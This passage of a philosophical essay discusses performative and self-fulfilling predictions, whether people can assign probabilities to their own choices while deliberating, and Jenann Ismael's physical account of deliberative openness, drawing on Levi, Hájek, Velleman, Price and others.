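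Even a forecaster who may answer with a probability sometimes has no correct forecast to publish. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A government orders social distancing if the published probability of a large outbreak is above ½. A large outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Any forecast above ½ therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1. Forecasts can take every value between 0 and 1, but the true probability jumps from 1 to 0 at ½ and never equals the forecast. The forecaster can still correctly publish two conditional forecasts, one for each policy, much as Watkins proposed to add conditions to the forecast about Katie.

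Votes come in whole numbers, so strictly speaking every election response jumps. If the jumps are only a few votes, some forecast will be off by no more than about that many, which hardly matters to a pollster. A jump as large as the government's could leave every forecast off by enough to matter.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters can cope even with large jumps if they may choose among forecasts at random and have to be right only on average. Take Scriven's candidate, who gets 55% if the forecast has her losing and 45% if it has her winning. A pollster could toss a coin and publish either 49.9% or 50.1%. Over many such elections, the average forecast and the average result would both be 50%, and no test that treats these two nearly equal forecasts alike would reveal an error. Yet the pollster would name the wrong winner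 every time. Perdomo proves that forecasts can meet demanding standards of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. (Reflective oracles, which answer questions about artificial agents that consult them, also rely on randomness.)

### More than one true story

Other populations have several self-consistent forecasts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. A forecast that all the depositors will withdraw their money comes true if they believe it, and so does a forecast that none of them will.

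Voters may respond to a forecast in ways that make it false or help make it true. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) predicts that prediction markets' published odds will be self-defeating when a victory looks so certain that supporters stay at home, or when the trailing side mobilises in response. The odds are more likely to be self-fulfilling when there are no competing signals, such as polls or expert consensus.

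When several forecasts would each come true if published, the facts that the forecaster starts from do not determine which one to publish. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI system for the probability that her startup will succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. An answer of 0.1 would discourage everyone enough to make it correct, and 0.9 would encourage them enough to make it correct. An answer of 0.8 would also be correct, though precariously. By picking one of these numbers, the system makes a decision about her company. The same applies to Goldman's book. If two different texts would both have been right about him, whoever put one of them on the shelf helped to determine how his life went.

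Heitzig wants to remove this choice by having the system report a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on the whole answer or any part of it, including the empty part, which stands for no answer. A theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest such set exists, even if the response jumps. For the two-light box, the set includes both 0 and 1 as probabilities that the green light will be on, which is correct but useless because it amounts to "red or green".

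### Whether the reader should stop deliberating

Suppose Katie's book contains a true entry that she will pass an exam on Friday. She may be tempted to reason as follows.

1. I know that I will pass.
2. So I will pass whether or not I study.
3. So there is no point in studying.

The philosopher Richard Holton discusses reasoning of this kind in *From Determinism to Resignation; and How to Stop It* (2013). A few philosophers have thought that determinism should lead to resignation, because what will be will be. Holton agrees with the usual verdict that this is a mistake because it confuses determinism with fatalism. In a deterministic world, Katie's result may still depend on her studying.

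But Holton finds a parallel argument from predictability plausible. Predictability is the thesis that people can know what will happen, and he thinks our ordinary attitudes to action might be badly mistaken if it were true. A strong argument that it is false reassures him, and he concludes that we should distinguish clearly between determinism and predictability.

Katie can't rely on that reassurance, because she has read the entry and knows that it is true. The argument from predictability also does more than repeat the fatalist's mistake, because people normally treat what they know as fixed when they plan. If Katie knows that the library is closed on Thursday, she doesn't consider studying there that day, so it may seem that she should treat her exam result the same way.

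The flaw is in step 2, which can mean two things. It may mean only that Katie will either study and pass or not study and pass. This follows from step 1, but it gives her no reason to stop studying. Or it may mean that she would still pass if she didn't study. This would give her a reason to stop, but it doesn't follow from step 1, because her exam result, unlike the library's opening hours, may depend on what she does. If nobody passes without studying, she can infer from the entry that she will study, but not that she doesn't need to.

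The same applies to deliberation. An entry might read "After comparing her bad night with her doctor's advice, she has tea." If the entry is true because she makes that comparison, she can't use it as a reason to skip the comparison. She learns from the entry what she will drink, but her choice is still deliberatively open, and still not nomically open.

Some true predictions do give their readers a reason to stop trying. If Katie reads that her cold will be gone by Friday with or without tablets, she needn't take them. Reading only that it will be gone by Friday doesn't give her a reason to skip them, because that might be true only because she takes them. She needs to know why the prediction is true, and she can't learn that from the outcome alone.

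How Katie reasons about the book also affects what it can correctly contain. Suppose she will pass if and only if she studies, and she gives up studying after reading any entry about her result. Then only "She will fail" can be correct, because reading either entry would make her give up and fail. (MacKay would call that entry an adjusted forecast if its truth depended on her believing it.) If instead she keeps studying whatever she reads, only "She will pass" can be correct.

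## A person asked for the odds of her own choice

A reader who correctly learns from her book that she will pass an exam knows the outcome for certain. Most people are less certain about their own choices. After ten years of drinking coffee, Katie might put the chance that she will have coffee today at 90%. Philosophers disagree about whether she can sensibly assign such a probability while she is still deciding.

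### Deciding what one already knows

Carl Ginet (1962) and Richard Taylor (1964) argued that nobody can deliberate about what she already knows she will do. Deliberating is trying to decide, and this knowledge seems to leave nothing to decide. Ginet also argued that decisions have no causes. If a decision had causes, he reasoned, the person could in principle learn about them and infer her decision in advance, but she cannot know it in advance.

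Even if nobody could know her own decision in advance, it wouldn't follow that the decision was uncaused. The two-light box is a counterexample, since its light has causes even though no predictor can press the matching button.

In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) denies that knowing what you will choose rules out deliberating about it. Suppose a woman is considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend, who knows her well, is sure that she will, and the woman trusts her friend's judgement. "Yes, I know I will," she admits. But she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to, so she still has a decision to make. Coming to see them that way gives her no reason to doubt the prediction. The example relies on testimony because, if she had predicted her choice by weighing the reasons herself, Ginet could say that she had already decided.

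According to Hieronymi, a person who is deciding needs to see the future as open only in the sense that it depends on her decision. She can still be certain of what will happen, since she may also be certain of what she will decide.

Ginet could reply that the woman is only very confident in her friend, which falls short of knowledge. This is plausible, because people rarely trust anyone's forecast of a momentous choice completely. But Ginet would then be conceding that the woman can be 95% or 99% sure of her choice while making it, which other philosophers have denied.

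### Deliberation crowds out prediction

The slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" comes from the American philosopher Isaac Levi. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the thesis. On the weak version, a person who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, she gives them no probabilities at all. These are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly she believes something.

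The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong version in 1977. He thought probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's own control. Hájek (2016) replied "I don't" in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*.

Levi's version applies only to the choice a person is making now. He allows Katie to estimate how likely she is to have coffee next Tuesday, just as she might for someone else. He also lets her be certain that she will take one of today's options, as long as she doesn't rule any of them out.

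Philosophers have defended three versions of the thesis, which differ in strength: that a deliberating person cannot have probabilities for her options, that she should not have them, and that she should not use them in deciding. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) says that having them is not incoherent, but she should not have them if they are to guide her bets.

### A bet that changes the choice

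A traditional way to measure how strongly someone believes something is to offer her bets. If Katie would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it rains, her probability for rain is 0.7. Her probability is the ratio of price to payout, so for moderate sums she should also be willing to pay $7 for a bet that pays $10 if it rains.

Suppose she is choosing between coffee, which is worth 10 to her, and tea, which is worth 9. Someone offers her a bet that she will have tea, with the money measured on the same scale. If she takes the bet and has tea, she gets 9 plus her net winnings.

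| Price of the bet | Payout if she has tea | Price ÷ payout | Value of tea with the bet | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 9.50 | Refuse the bet and have coffee |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 11 | Take the bet and have tea |
| 98 | 100 | 0.98 | 11 | Take the bet and have tea |

The first two bets have the same ratio, but Katie should refuse one and take the other. The third would normally attract only someone at least 98% sure that she will choose tea, yet she should take it even though she would have had coffee without the bet. Her decision should depend only on whether her net winnings would exceed 1, the amount by which she prefers coffee to tea. Spohn concluded that such bets do not measure any belief about what she will do.

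Levi's argument uses a bet on the option Katie prefers, which is coffee. Suppose the bet costs 4 and pays 5 if she chooses coffee. She then has four options: coffee with the bet, worth 11; coffee without it, worth 10; tea without it, worth 9; and tea with it, worth 5. She should take the bet and have coffee. The same reasoning applies at any price below 5, and at 5 she loses nothing by betting. If bets measured her belief, she would be certain that she will choose coffee.

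Levi holds that an option is not available to a person who is certain she won't take it. Coffee would then be Katie's only available option, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. To avoid this result, Levi says that Katie should not assign probabilities to her own options.

Rabinowicz objects that Spohn's argument seems to assume that Katie is certain she will do whatever pays best. Suppose instead that after betting on tea she has a 10% chance of absent-mindedly making coffee. The bet that costs 98 is then worth only

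0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (10 − 98) = 1.1,

so she should refuse it and have coffee. A bet that costs 1 and pays 3 offers the same net winnings but is worth 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 10.8, so she should take it. Once she has doubts about what she will do, the price matters again. Levi answers that such doubts don't belong in the example, because Katie controls both the bet and the drink and can choose them together.

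But Rabinowicz accepts that a weaker form of the argument succeeds. If an offer would change how likely Katie is to do something, it can't measure how likely she was to do it before. He concludes that probabilities and betting rates sometimes differ, and Hájek has an example that doesn't involve a choice. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake worrying about it. It doesn't follow that he had no opinion before someone offered him the bet.

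Rabinowicz also describes a way to measure Katie's belief that, in principle, wouldn't influence her choice. She agrees to a price for a bet on coffee without any idea whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. Buying would give her a reason to have coffee and selling a reason to have tea, so the agreement favours neither. If her probability for coffee is 0.8 and the bet pays 10, a price of 8 gives her an expected gain of zero on either side. At any other price, one side has an expected loss, and a cautious person would refuse. Rabinowicz admits that the method is hardly practical, because people are almost never this uncertain about which side they will get, but it shows that a probability for one's own choice can have some connection with betting.

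### Does the probability disappear?

Hájek draws out some odd consequences of the strong version. Suppose he thinks he is as likely to order red wine tonight as white. When he starts to deliberate, he is supposed to lose this estimate, although he has learned nothing that counts against it. He also can't have probabilities for some events other than his own choices. If he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't have a probability for her worrying, because it would equal his probability for going.

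Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that such gaps are common and harmless. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. Over lunch she found new evidence, and she is now pacing the garden, working out what it means. Saying that she is still 75% confident would be misleading, but she has not yet reached a new figure. Liu and Price regard deliberation as another kind of updating, which leaves the same temporary gap.

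The comparison works for Marple because she has evidence that could change her estimate. Katie may have none when she starts to think about breakfast. Liu and Price recognise this difference and offer a further argument, based on what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks Katie whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window rather than examining her own mind. If someone asks whether she will have toast, she likewise considers the toast rather than her record of ordering it. Liu and Price imagine a guest-house owner asking a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it. They argue that the second question only repeats the first for someone who is still deciding.

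But a guest could naturally reply, "I haven't decided yet, but I usually do." This answers the second question without answering the first. Transparency explains why his record can't make the decision for him, but it doesn't show that he has no opinion about how the decision will probably go. Liu and Price allow that he could remember his earlier estimate, or carry a phone that calculates one. They say that whether to call this his credence (the technical term for a subjective probability) is partly a matter of terminology. So on an ordinary understanding of belief, a deliberating person can have such a probability, and anyone who claims that she should not have one needs a reason to think it would do harm.

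### Whether she should use it

Spohn's simplest argument was that these probabilities are useless, because people choose the option they like most, however likely they are to choose it. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, agrees that beliefs about one's own acts do not help to justify them, but thinks they help to explain how deliberation causes action. As Katie comes to see coffee as the better option, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided.

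In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) find little real disagreement here. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who developed the betting account of belief in the 1920s, described a person's own act as "something it is within our power to make true or false". He would have called Katie's growing confidence a developing intention, whereas Joyce calls it a belief. Joyce also holds that a person who is deliberating may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, and that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should."

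That reasoning is a fallacy when the probability is supposed to make the option better. A 90% chance that Katie will have coffee doesn't make the coffee taste better. But the probability may be evidence about something else that matters. In a well-known puzzle, a traveller can spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo and knows that Death has predicted which city she will choose and will be waiting there. The more she leans towards Aleppo, the more reason she has to think that Death will be there, and so to prefer Damascus. As she leans towards Damascus, she has more reason to prefer Aleppo. Rabinowicz points out that probabilities for her options help to explain why she can't settle on either. He adds that such probabilities can save effort, because a person may not want to spend much time considering an option that looks bad and that she is unlikely to choose.

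In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova argues that Hájek missed the most plausible version of the thesis. She describes its defenders as holding that it is irrational to take predictions of one's own choice into account while deliberating. This would be a rule about using a probability, so a person could follow it and still assign a probability to her choice.

A complete ban would be too strict for plans that include later choices. Stephen White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), argues for a narrower limit. In his example, which Hieronymi discusses, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's confidence eventually. He might reveal the secret now to impress a popular crowd, reasoning that he will reveal it anyway. Or he might reveal it now, when it will do little damage, because he expects that he would otherwise reveal it later, when it would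 do much more. Pierre makes the same prediction in both cases, but White's limit rules out only the first piece of reasoning, in which he treats his own weakness as an opportunity.

### Velleman's epistemic freedom

If Joyce is right that a decision involves a belief, Katie seems able to form this belief without evidence for it. The philosopher David Velleman defended this idea in the 1989 paper "Epistemic Freedom". As Holton explains in the course notes *Free Will XV*, Velleman takes an intention to be a person's belief that she will do something because of that very belief. If Katie concludes "I'll have tea", she has tea, and the same goes for coffee. The two conclusions are incompatible, but whichever she reaches will be correct. Before she reaches one, she may therefore believe either, regardless of her evidence. Velleman called this epistemic freedom and thought that people easily mistake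 it for having a future that the past has left open.

MacKay's suggestible Katie was in a similar position, since either of the scientist's forecasts would have come true if she had believed it, but a person asked for the odds of her own choice supplies the forecast herself. Joyce argues, in a passage that Liu and Price quote, that her belief is not wishful thinking, because it produces evidence for itself as it grows stronger. Ismael also treats a decision as confirming itself. Fernandes (2016) notes in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* that Velleman identifies a decision with a belief about what one will do, while Joyce and Ismael identify it with a belief about what one will decide.

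Epistemic freedom consists of two conditional facts, that Katie would be right if she concluded "tea" and that she would be right if she concluded "coffee". Both can be true in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws fix which conclusion she reaches, so epistemic freedom does not make the future nomically open.

Self-fulfilling beliefs are not enough for deliberative openness. Suppose an insomniac will relax and fall asleep if she believes she will, and will lie awake if she believes she won't. Either belief would come true, but falling asleep is still not something she decides to do. Deliberative openness also requires a person's reasons to influence which belief she forms. The rewired Katie's reasons had no such influence, because she believed whatever a voice told her.

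The licence also has limits. A smoker may sincerely conclude that she will never smoke again, then smoke that evening. Her conclusion doesn't make itself true, so she can't ignore the evidence of her five failed attempts to give up. For the same reason, people can more safely disregard their past behaviour when deciding what to have for breakfast than when making resolutions they will have to keep for years.

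### What a determinist has to believe

Suppose Katie accepts determinism. She then believes that the past and the laws already rule out either coffee or tea, though she doesn't know which. Peter van Inwagen argued that nobody can deliberate while believing this about her options. He imagined someone in a room with two doors who believes that one is locked but has no idea which. That person can't deliberate about which door to leave by, only about which door to try. If van Inwagen is right, a determinist contradicts herself whenever she deliberates.

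Derk Pereboom answered in 2008 with two conditions for rational deliberation, both of which a determinist can meet. First, Katie must be uncertain whether she will have coffee and whether she will have tea, and she must see no conflict between either option and anything she is treating as settled. Second, she must believe of each drink that if she judged it best, she would normally have it on the basis of that judgement.

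The person in the room meets the first condition, because she doesn't know which door she will leave by. She doesn't meet the second, because the left door may be locked, so she doesn't believe that she would leave by it if she judged it best. Katie meets both conditions. If determinism rules out tea, it does so through the causes that lead her to judge coffee better. No obstacle would stop her from having tea if she judged tea better. She can believe that she would have whichever drink she judged better, while also believing that the past allows only one of them.

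The first condition conflicts with Hieronymi's example of a woman who knows that she will adopt a child and still has to decide. If the example is sound, deliberation doesn't require uncertainty, and the first condition is too strict. The second condition still holds, because the woman believes that what she does depends on what she concludes, and this belief amounts to deliberative openness. The belief is consistent with either accepting or rejecting determinism, but it does not answer the consequence argument.

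## Ismael's self-governing physical system

Pereboom's second condition requires Katie to believe that she would normally act on her judgement about which drink is best. Whether this belief is true depends on what kind of physical system she is. In *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), Ismael tries to describe that kind of system. In an early draft of the book's preface, *Physics and Free Will* (2014), she planned chapters on what distinguishes a person from a leaf in the wind, and from a worm or a calculator. She begins with a feeling she thinks everyone shares, that our choices are up to us, rather than with a definition of freedom.

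### A ship that steers by a map

Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, calls a system self-organising if its parts produce coordinated behaviour without anything directing them. In a termite colony, each termite only responds in a programmed way to its immediate surroundings, yet the colony builds elaborate structures, stores food for the winter and organises foraging expeditions. It therefore seems to have more control over what it does than a leaf blown by the wind, and observers easily suppose that something in the colony is directing the work. Another example is the hydra, a small freshwater animal. If someone cuts it in half, the upper half grows a new tail and the lower half a new head, although no part of the animal has a plan of the whole. Chemicals spread unevenly through its body, and their concentration at each point switches genes on or off there.

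A self-governing system collects information from its parts, combines it in a model of itself and its surroundings, and uses the model to direct the parts. Ismael's example is a ship, including its crew and instruments. Sailors take sightings and pass on readings without knowing the overall plan. Officers use the readings to mark the ship's position on a map, compare it with the destination and choose a direction. They then command the sailors who set the sails and rudder, the ship moves, and the next sightings show its new position. Ismael calls this cycle the self-representational loop, because the ship receives information about the effects of its own actions.

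The loop doesn't need anyone aboard, even the captain, to understand the whole ship. The map is the only place where all the information comes together. The same is true of people, whose brains, according to *On Being Someone*, contain no "indivisible nugget of self-hood".

Ismael makes the contrast more precise with response functions, which are rules that assign a response to each stimulus. Termites keep more or less the same rule. Conditioning can change an animal's rule, but only slowly. A self-governing system can change its rule from one moment to the next, as it updates its model. For example, a west wind always carries a drifting bottle east, but a ship in the same wind may sail north to a harbour today and stay at anchor there tomorrow.

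The loop also gives other people a way to influence the system. A legislature can change what a company does by sending an order to the head office, whereas changing what a termite colony does requires altering conditions all over the colony. A revealed prediction affects Katie as the order affects the company, by becoming one more item on her map.

Ismael told Lomeña Cantos, in *Interview by Andres Lomena Cantos about How Physics Makes Us Free*, that people have "pivotal control" over their behaviour. She means that fixing everything in a person's surroundings would not fix what they do, because that also depends on their decisions. But this is true only of their present surroundings. In a deterministic world, the whole past fixes both the marks on the ship's map, which come from earlier readings, and the course the officers choose. A self-governing system therefore depends less on the current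 stimulus than a bottle does, but it depends just as much on the past.

Self-governance is also too common to be the same thing as free will. Ismael's examples of it include centrally controlled economies and missiles that navigate by GPS. In the interview, she adds that people help form the self that governs them. They learn from their experiences and shape those experiences into values and goals, much as a writer makes a story out of events.

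Ismael's book compares a person to a corporation, in which an executive committee hears from the departments and decides for the whole. Deng and Landsman, in *Does physics make us free?*, object that Ismael assumes this comparison without arguing for it and takes no position on what it implies about consciousness. This is a gap in an account of the self, but it matters less for questions about prediction, which require only that people often act on a model of their situation.

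### Laws that act through deliberation

In a deterministic world, the state at midnight leads to the state at breakfast through a series of intermediate states, and some of these include Katie remembering her bad night and comparing coffee with tea. Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, writes that there is "no way to the future without passing through the deliberation". Ismael therefore rejects the idea, sometimes held by people who worry about determinism, that the laws of nature push Katie's hand towards the coffee whatever she is thinking. Even an outside predictor who calculated only the motions of particles would be calculating Katie's deliberation, because some of those motions make it up. Her heartbeat, by contrast, doesn't pass through her deliberation.

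This is a good answer to a fatalist, who thinks that Katie's decision makes no difference, but it does not yet answer the consequence argument. Van Inwagen can agree that the past and the laws produce her act through her deliberation and still keep all his premises.

In *How Physics Makes Us Free*, Ismael therefore disputes the premises about the past and the laws, and a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains why. Typical deterministic laws work equally well in reverse, so Katie's breakfast limits what the past can have been like at the microscopic level, just as the past limits her breakfast. Ismael also treats the laws that describe the universe as a whole as summaries of everything that ever happens, including Katie's breakfasts, so her breakfasts help to make these laws what they are.

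The reviewer accepts Ismael's argument about the past but doubts her argument about laws. In a world of Newtonian particles, the laws of motion, gravity and electrical force already fix the future if nothing else exists. These laws describe how small systems behave, and it is hard to see how Katie's choices could help make them true. Deng and Landsman also find it unclear how Ismael can hold both that the laws are not "in place" before people act and that past, present and future all exist together.

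The argument about the past is stronger because it shows that a fact can entail Katie's act without forcing her to do it. But she still can't choose what happened before she was born, and an incompatibilist will say that this is all the premise means.

### Ignorance, disturbance and interference

Ismael's later article *The Open Universe* is about how an agent's knowledge affects the world it describes. The *Australasian Philosophical Review* published it with eight commentaries and her reply, which went online in August 2025.

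In the reply, Ismael distinguishes ignorance, disturbance and interference as obstacles to knowledge. If a wall blocks Katie's view of the street, she is ignorant of what is happening there, but it happens regardless of what she thinks. If she lets some air escape while connecting a gauge to a bicycle tyre, she disturbs the pressure she is measuring. The tyre still had a definite pressure beforehand, and she could work it out from the reading if she knew how much air she had lost. With interference, the fact itself depends on how someone represents it. If a pollster's forecast changes the vote, the result she wants to know includes the effect of her forecast, so she isn't trying to recover an earlier result.

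Ismael's simplest example is a computer that stores as many facts about the world as its programmers can supply and displays answers to factual questions. Someone asks it, "Is the answer about to appear 'no'?" The computer is wrong if it displays "yes", because the answer that appeared was not "no", and wrong if it displays "no", because the answer was "no". More data wouldn't help. Another computer could answer correctly, and so could this one at any other time.

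To ban the question, the programmers would have to ban a question about an ordinary physical event. If they instead treated the statement that "no" will appear on the screen as neither true nor false, they would have to treat statements about a camera's recording of the screen, or about the words of a person reading the answer aloud, in the same way, and there is no obvious limit to the statements this would affect.

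There is a settled fact about what will appear, but the computer can't state it in the required way. The same is true of the two-light box and the question that defeats Wolpert's Laplace.

The physicist Carlo Rovelli finds the paradox easy to dismiss. In *Comment on Jenann Ismael's "The Open Universe"*, he points out that the question amounts to an instruction to print "no" if the computer prints "yes", and "yes" if it prints "no". This instruction contradicts itself, so nobody can carry it out. Rovelli thinks the future would look open to an agent even without paradoxes, because what she knows affects what she does. Ismael agrees, and says she used the paradox only as a clear example of interference.

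### A question with several true answers

A small change to the question makes it impossible for the computer to be wrong.

| Question | If the computer displays "yes" | If the computer displays "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is "no" about to appear? | False | False |
| Is "yes" about to appear? | True | True |

Ismael calls the first case negative interference and the second positive interference. The question "What word is about to appear?" has even more true answers, since any word that the computer displays will be right.

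Unlike the two-light box, which required P = not-P, this setup only requires P = P, which every answer satisfies. The requirement to tell the truth therefore doesn't determine what the computer should display. If the computer inspects its own program and finds a line that will make it display "yes", its evidence supports "yes", but it would also be right if it displayed "no" instead. Ismael writes that at this point "the prediction becomes a decision".

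Katie is in a similar position when she chooses a drink, as in Velleman's account of epistemic freedom. Ismael shows how this affects prediction with a causal diagram. Let B be Katie's decision and E what she drinks. Let A be everything in her history that influences E only through B, such as her doctor's advice. Hunger, mood and weakness of will can also influence E without going through B. If these other influences stay the same, then

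Pr(E given A and B) = Pr(E given B).

Someone who knows Katie's decision learns nothing more about what she will drink from her doctor's advice. In statistical terms, the decision "screens off" her history from her drink. So to predict her drink from that history, Katie first has to predict her decision. Ismael argues that she can ignore evidence about what she will decide, because at the moment of decision, whatever she says she is deciding will be correct.

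The equation applies only to someone who already knows the decision. Before Katie decides, ten years of coffee are still good evidence about what she will decide. Ismael allows for this elsewhere, saying that her husband can predict what she will order in a restaurant and that she can predict herself in all kinds of ways. Katie can therefore infer from the evidence what she will probably decide, but a different decision wouldn't be mistaken just because it went against that evidence.

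The limits of epistemic freedom apply here too. A decision doesn't guarantee the act, as with the smoker's resolution, and in a deterministic world the computer could actually give only one of its true answers.

### A chess player and her own moves

In chess, both players see the whole board, so they have the same information about the position. But each treats her own future moves differently from her opponent's. Black predicts White's moves from past games and corrects bad guesses as the game goes on, but she chooses her own moves by working out which would help her win.

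Suppose a program playing White tries to calculate how the game will go. If it were calculating someone else's game, even one in which White was an exact copy of itself, it could work through the moves from beginning to end. In its own game, its first move depends on the result of the calculation it is doing, so whatever move it settles on will be the correct prediction. Black's reply will depend on that move, White's second move will depend on the reply, and so on. Ismael concludes that a player has to alternate between deciding and waiting, and can't compress these steps.

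This is slightly overstated. If White knows exactly how Black responds to every position, she can plan the whole game before it starts. She decides on her first move, works out Black's reply, decides on her second move, and continues to the end. She has to wait for Black's moves only if she doesn't know how Black will respond. Even with complete knowledge of Black, she still has to choose each of her own moves.

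Rovelli holds that even a strictly deterministic chess computer has an open future in a literal sense. The computer explores many possible continuations before it moves, and its future is open because its representation of the game contains them all. He accepts that in a complete microscopic description of the process from outside, the future would be no more open than the past. The continuations the computer considers are therefore not all compatible with its program and present state. They matter because the computer chooses its move by comparing them.

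### Records and the direction of time

The laws connect Katie's decision with earlier events as well as later ones, so interference alone doesn't explain why people regard the future as open and the past as fixed. Ismael explains this difference using thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside. Milk can be spread through a cup of coffee in far more ways than it can stay in one spot, so entropy rises as the milk mixes in.

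Ismael adopts an account by the philosopher David Albert, which makes three assumptions:

1. Particles obey Newton's laws, which work in both directions of time.
2. If all we know about a system is how it looks on a large scale, we should spread our probability evenly over the microscopic states that fit. This is the Statistical Postulate.
3. The universe had very low entropy in the distant past. This is the Past Hypothesis.

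Together they make it overwhelmingly probable that entropy rises. They also explain why the present contains detailed records of the past, such as a skier's tracks in the snow, but not of the future.

To find out what Katie can affect, Ismael compares how probable other events are given each thing Katie might do. If Katie walks across a beach, there will very probably be new footprints afterwards, and if she stays on the path, there won't. But if someone else crossed the beach an hour ago, their footprints are already there, and given those footprints, Katie's choice makes no difference to the probability that someone made them. Ismael thinks that traces like these keep the past in general from depending on present choices. She calls the argument a sketch, and whether traces do this completely or only approximately is still under discussion.

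On this account, the effects of an action are records of it, so they lie in its future, as the footprints do. They are also strongest close to the agent. Katie's decision makes a large difference to her breakfast and none to whether the sun comes up tomorrow.

Shrapnel, Evans and Milburn (2023), in *Stepping down from mere appearance*, describe a simple machine, powered by a temperature difference, that would have this orientation in time. It acts on its surroundings, simulates the sensation that should follow, and compares this with what its sensors detect. When the two differ, it adjusts its internal settings, which reduces the energy it wastes. To learn, it has to match each sensation with the action it belongs to, so its own actions put its records in order. The model makes it plausible that an agent's sense of time would follow the thermodynamic direction, but it doesn't show that such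 an agent has more than one possible future.

### Price's observing angels

Price thinks a system can experience interference without having any sense of control. His example borrows the angels from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*, who listen to the thoughts of people in Berlin. In Price's version, each angel sits on one Berliner's shoulder and tries to predict what she will do. The angels have no preferences about the material world and make no decisions about it. But the angel's presence affects how she behaves in ways the angel can't foresee, so some of its predictions are self-defeating.

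Price then imagines a mind that relates to its own body as an angel does to its Berliner. The mind gathers information about what its body will do, and its predictions affect the body's behaviour, but it never uses the information to steer the body. Price suggests that people who have been severely depressed may have experienced something close to this.

The example shows that interference is not enough for agency, as does the insomniac whose belief sends her to sleep, which is a case of positive interference. Ismael accepts this conclusion. She uses "agent" in a thin sense for anything whose behaviour is part of what happens, even a rock, and builds up to deliberation in stages. She defines deliberation as the strategic use of interference to change how probable other events are. Deliberative openness therefore requires the self-governing loop as well as interference.

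Price also thinks that Ismael hasn't fully explained why we can't affect the past. If people who grew up in Berlin tend to choose a certain kind of doughnut, then seeing a woman choose one is some evidence that she grew up there. But it makes no sense for her to choose the doughnut in order to have grown up in Berlin, because a choice made for that reason would no longer be evidence of where she grew up. According to Price, her deliberation breaks the usual connection with the past because it comes before the choice. If it came afterwards, it would break the connection with later events instead. He therefore thinks the direction in which we deliberate is part of the explanation. He supports this by imagining agents who act in a virtual world where entropy runs in the opposite direction to their own.

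Ismael replies that physics connects deliberation and entropy, regardless of what we can imagine. Real agents use up low-entropy energy to keep going, and they evolved to exploit the records around them, so they deliberate in the direction in which entropy rises. She is agnostic about what agents in Price's virtual world would mean by "the future". Both she and Price expect the direction of deliberation to match the direction of rising entropy in our world. They disagree about how to explain the difference between past and future, but this doesn't affect whether Katie's breakfast depends on her deliberation.

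### Zhu's objection

Zijian Zhu, another commentator, challenges Ismael's claim that this openness belongs to the world as well as to our picture of it. In a passage Ismael quotes, Zhu accuses her of sliding from "instability of representations to representations of instability". Katie's views of what she will do may change from minute to minute, but Zhu asks why Katie can't regard them as contrary views about the same, fixed piece of reality.

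Ismael answers by comparing two people who keep changing their minds. A detective first thinks that a crime was a robbery gone wrong, then suspects the husband, then the butler. A patient wavers all night between taking medicine for the rest of her life and having a risky operation that might cure her. The detective's changes of mind don't affect who committed the crime, but the patient's are part of the process that determines whether she has the operation. Ismael concludes that the patient can't treat whether she has the operation as fixed independently of how she represents it.

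The two cases differ, but a fact can depend on someone's deliberation and still be fixed. If the patient in a deterministic world refuses the operation, her refusal depends on her reasons, but the past and the laws of nature allowed only that outcome.

Some of what Ismael writes suggests a stronger conclusion, as when she calls the world itself "not yet achieved". But she also defines stability as a relation between an event and an act of representing it, and says that the instability she describes doesn't threaten objectivity or realism. On this definition, the patient's future is unstable because it varies with her deliberation. This claim is true and Zhu's charge doesn't apply to it, but a determinist has no reason to deny it.

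Zhu also worries that Ismael's reasoning would make the past unreal, since people lose and destroy records. Ismael answers that a record counts as available if any physically possible process could read it, whether or not anyone has preserved it.

### Is this openness only epistemic?

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller agree with Ismael that time itself doesn't flow, but they give less weight to interference than she does. In a passage she quotes, they say that all we are left with is the observation that a deliberative process can't predict its decision except by deciding, while "other processes can". Ismael replies that other people have to keep their predictions secret to prevent her from undermining them. She has the final say because the prediction has to fit her action.

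This reply explains what makes a prediction of her action correct, but not what fixes the action, which in a deterministic world is the past and the laws of nature.

Still, Katie's choice depends on how she weighs her reasons, even when she knows from long habit what she will have. This dependence is a fact about how she works, whether or not anyone knows about it, and a leaf in the wind has nothing like it. Ismael's account therefore gives deliberative openness a physical basis, and it would be misleading to call that openness merely epistemic.

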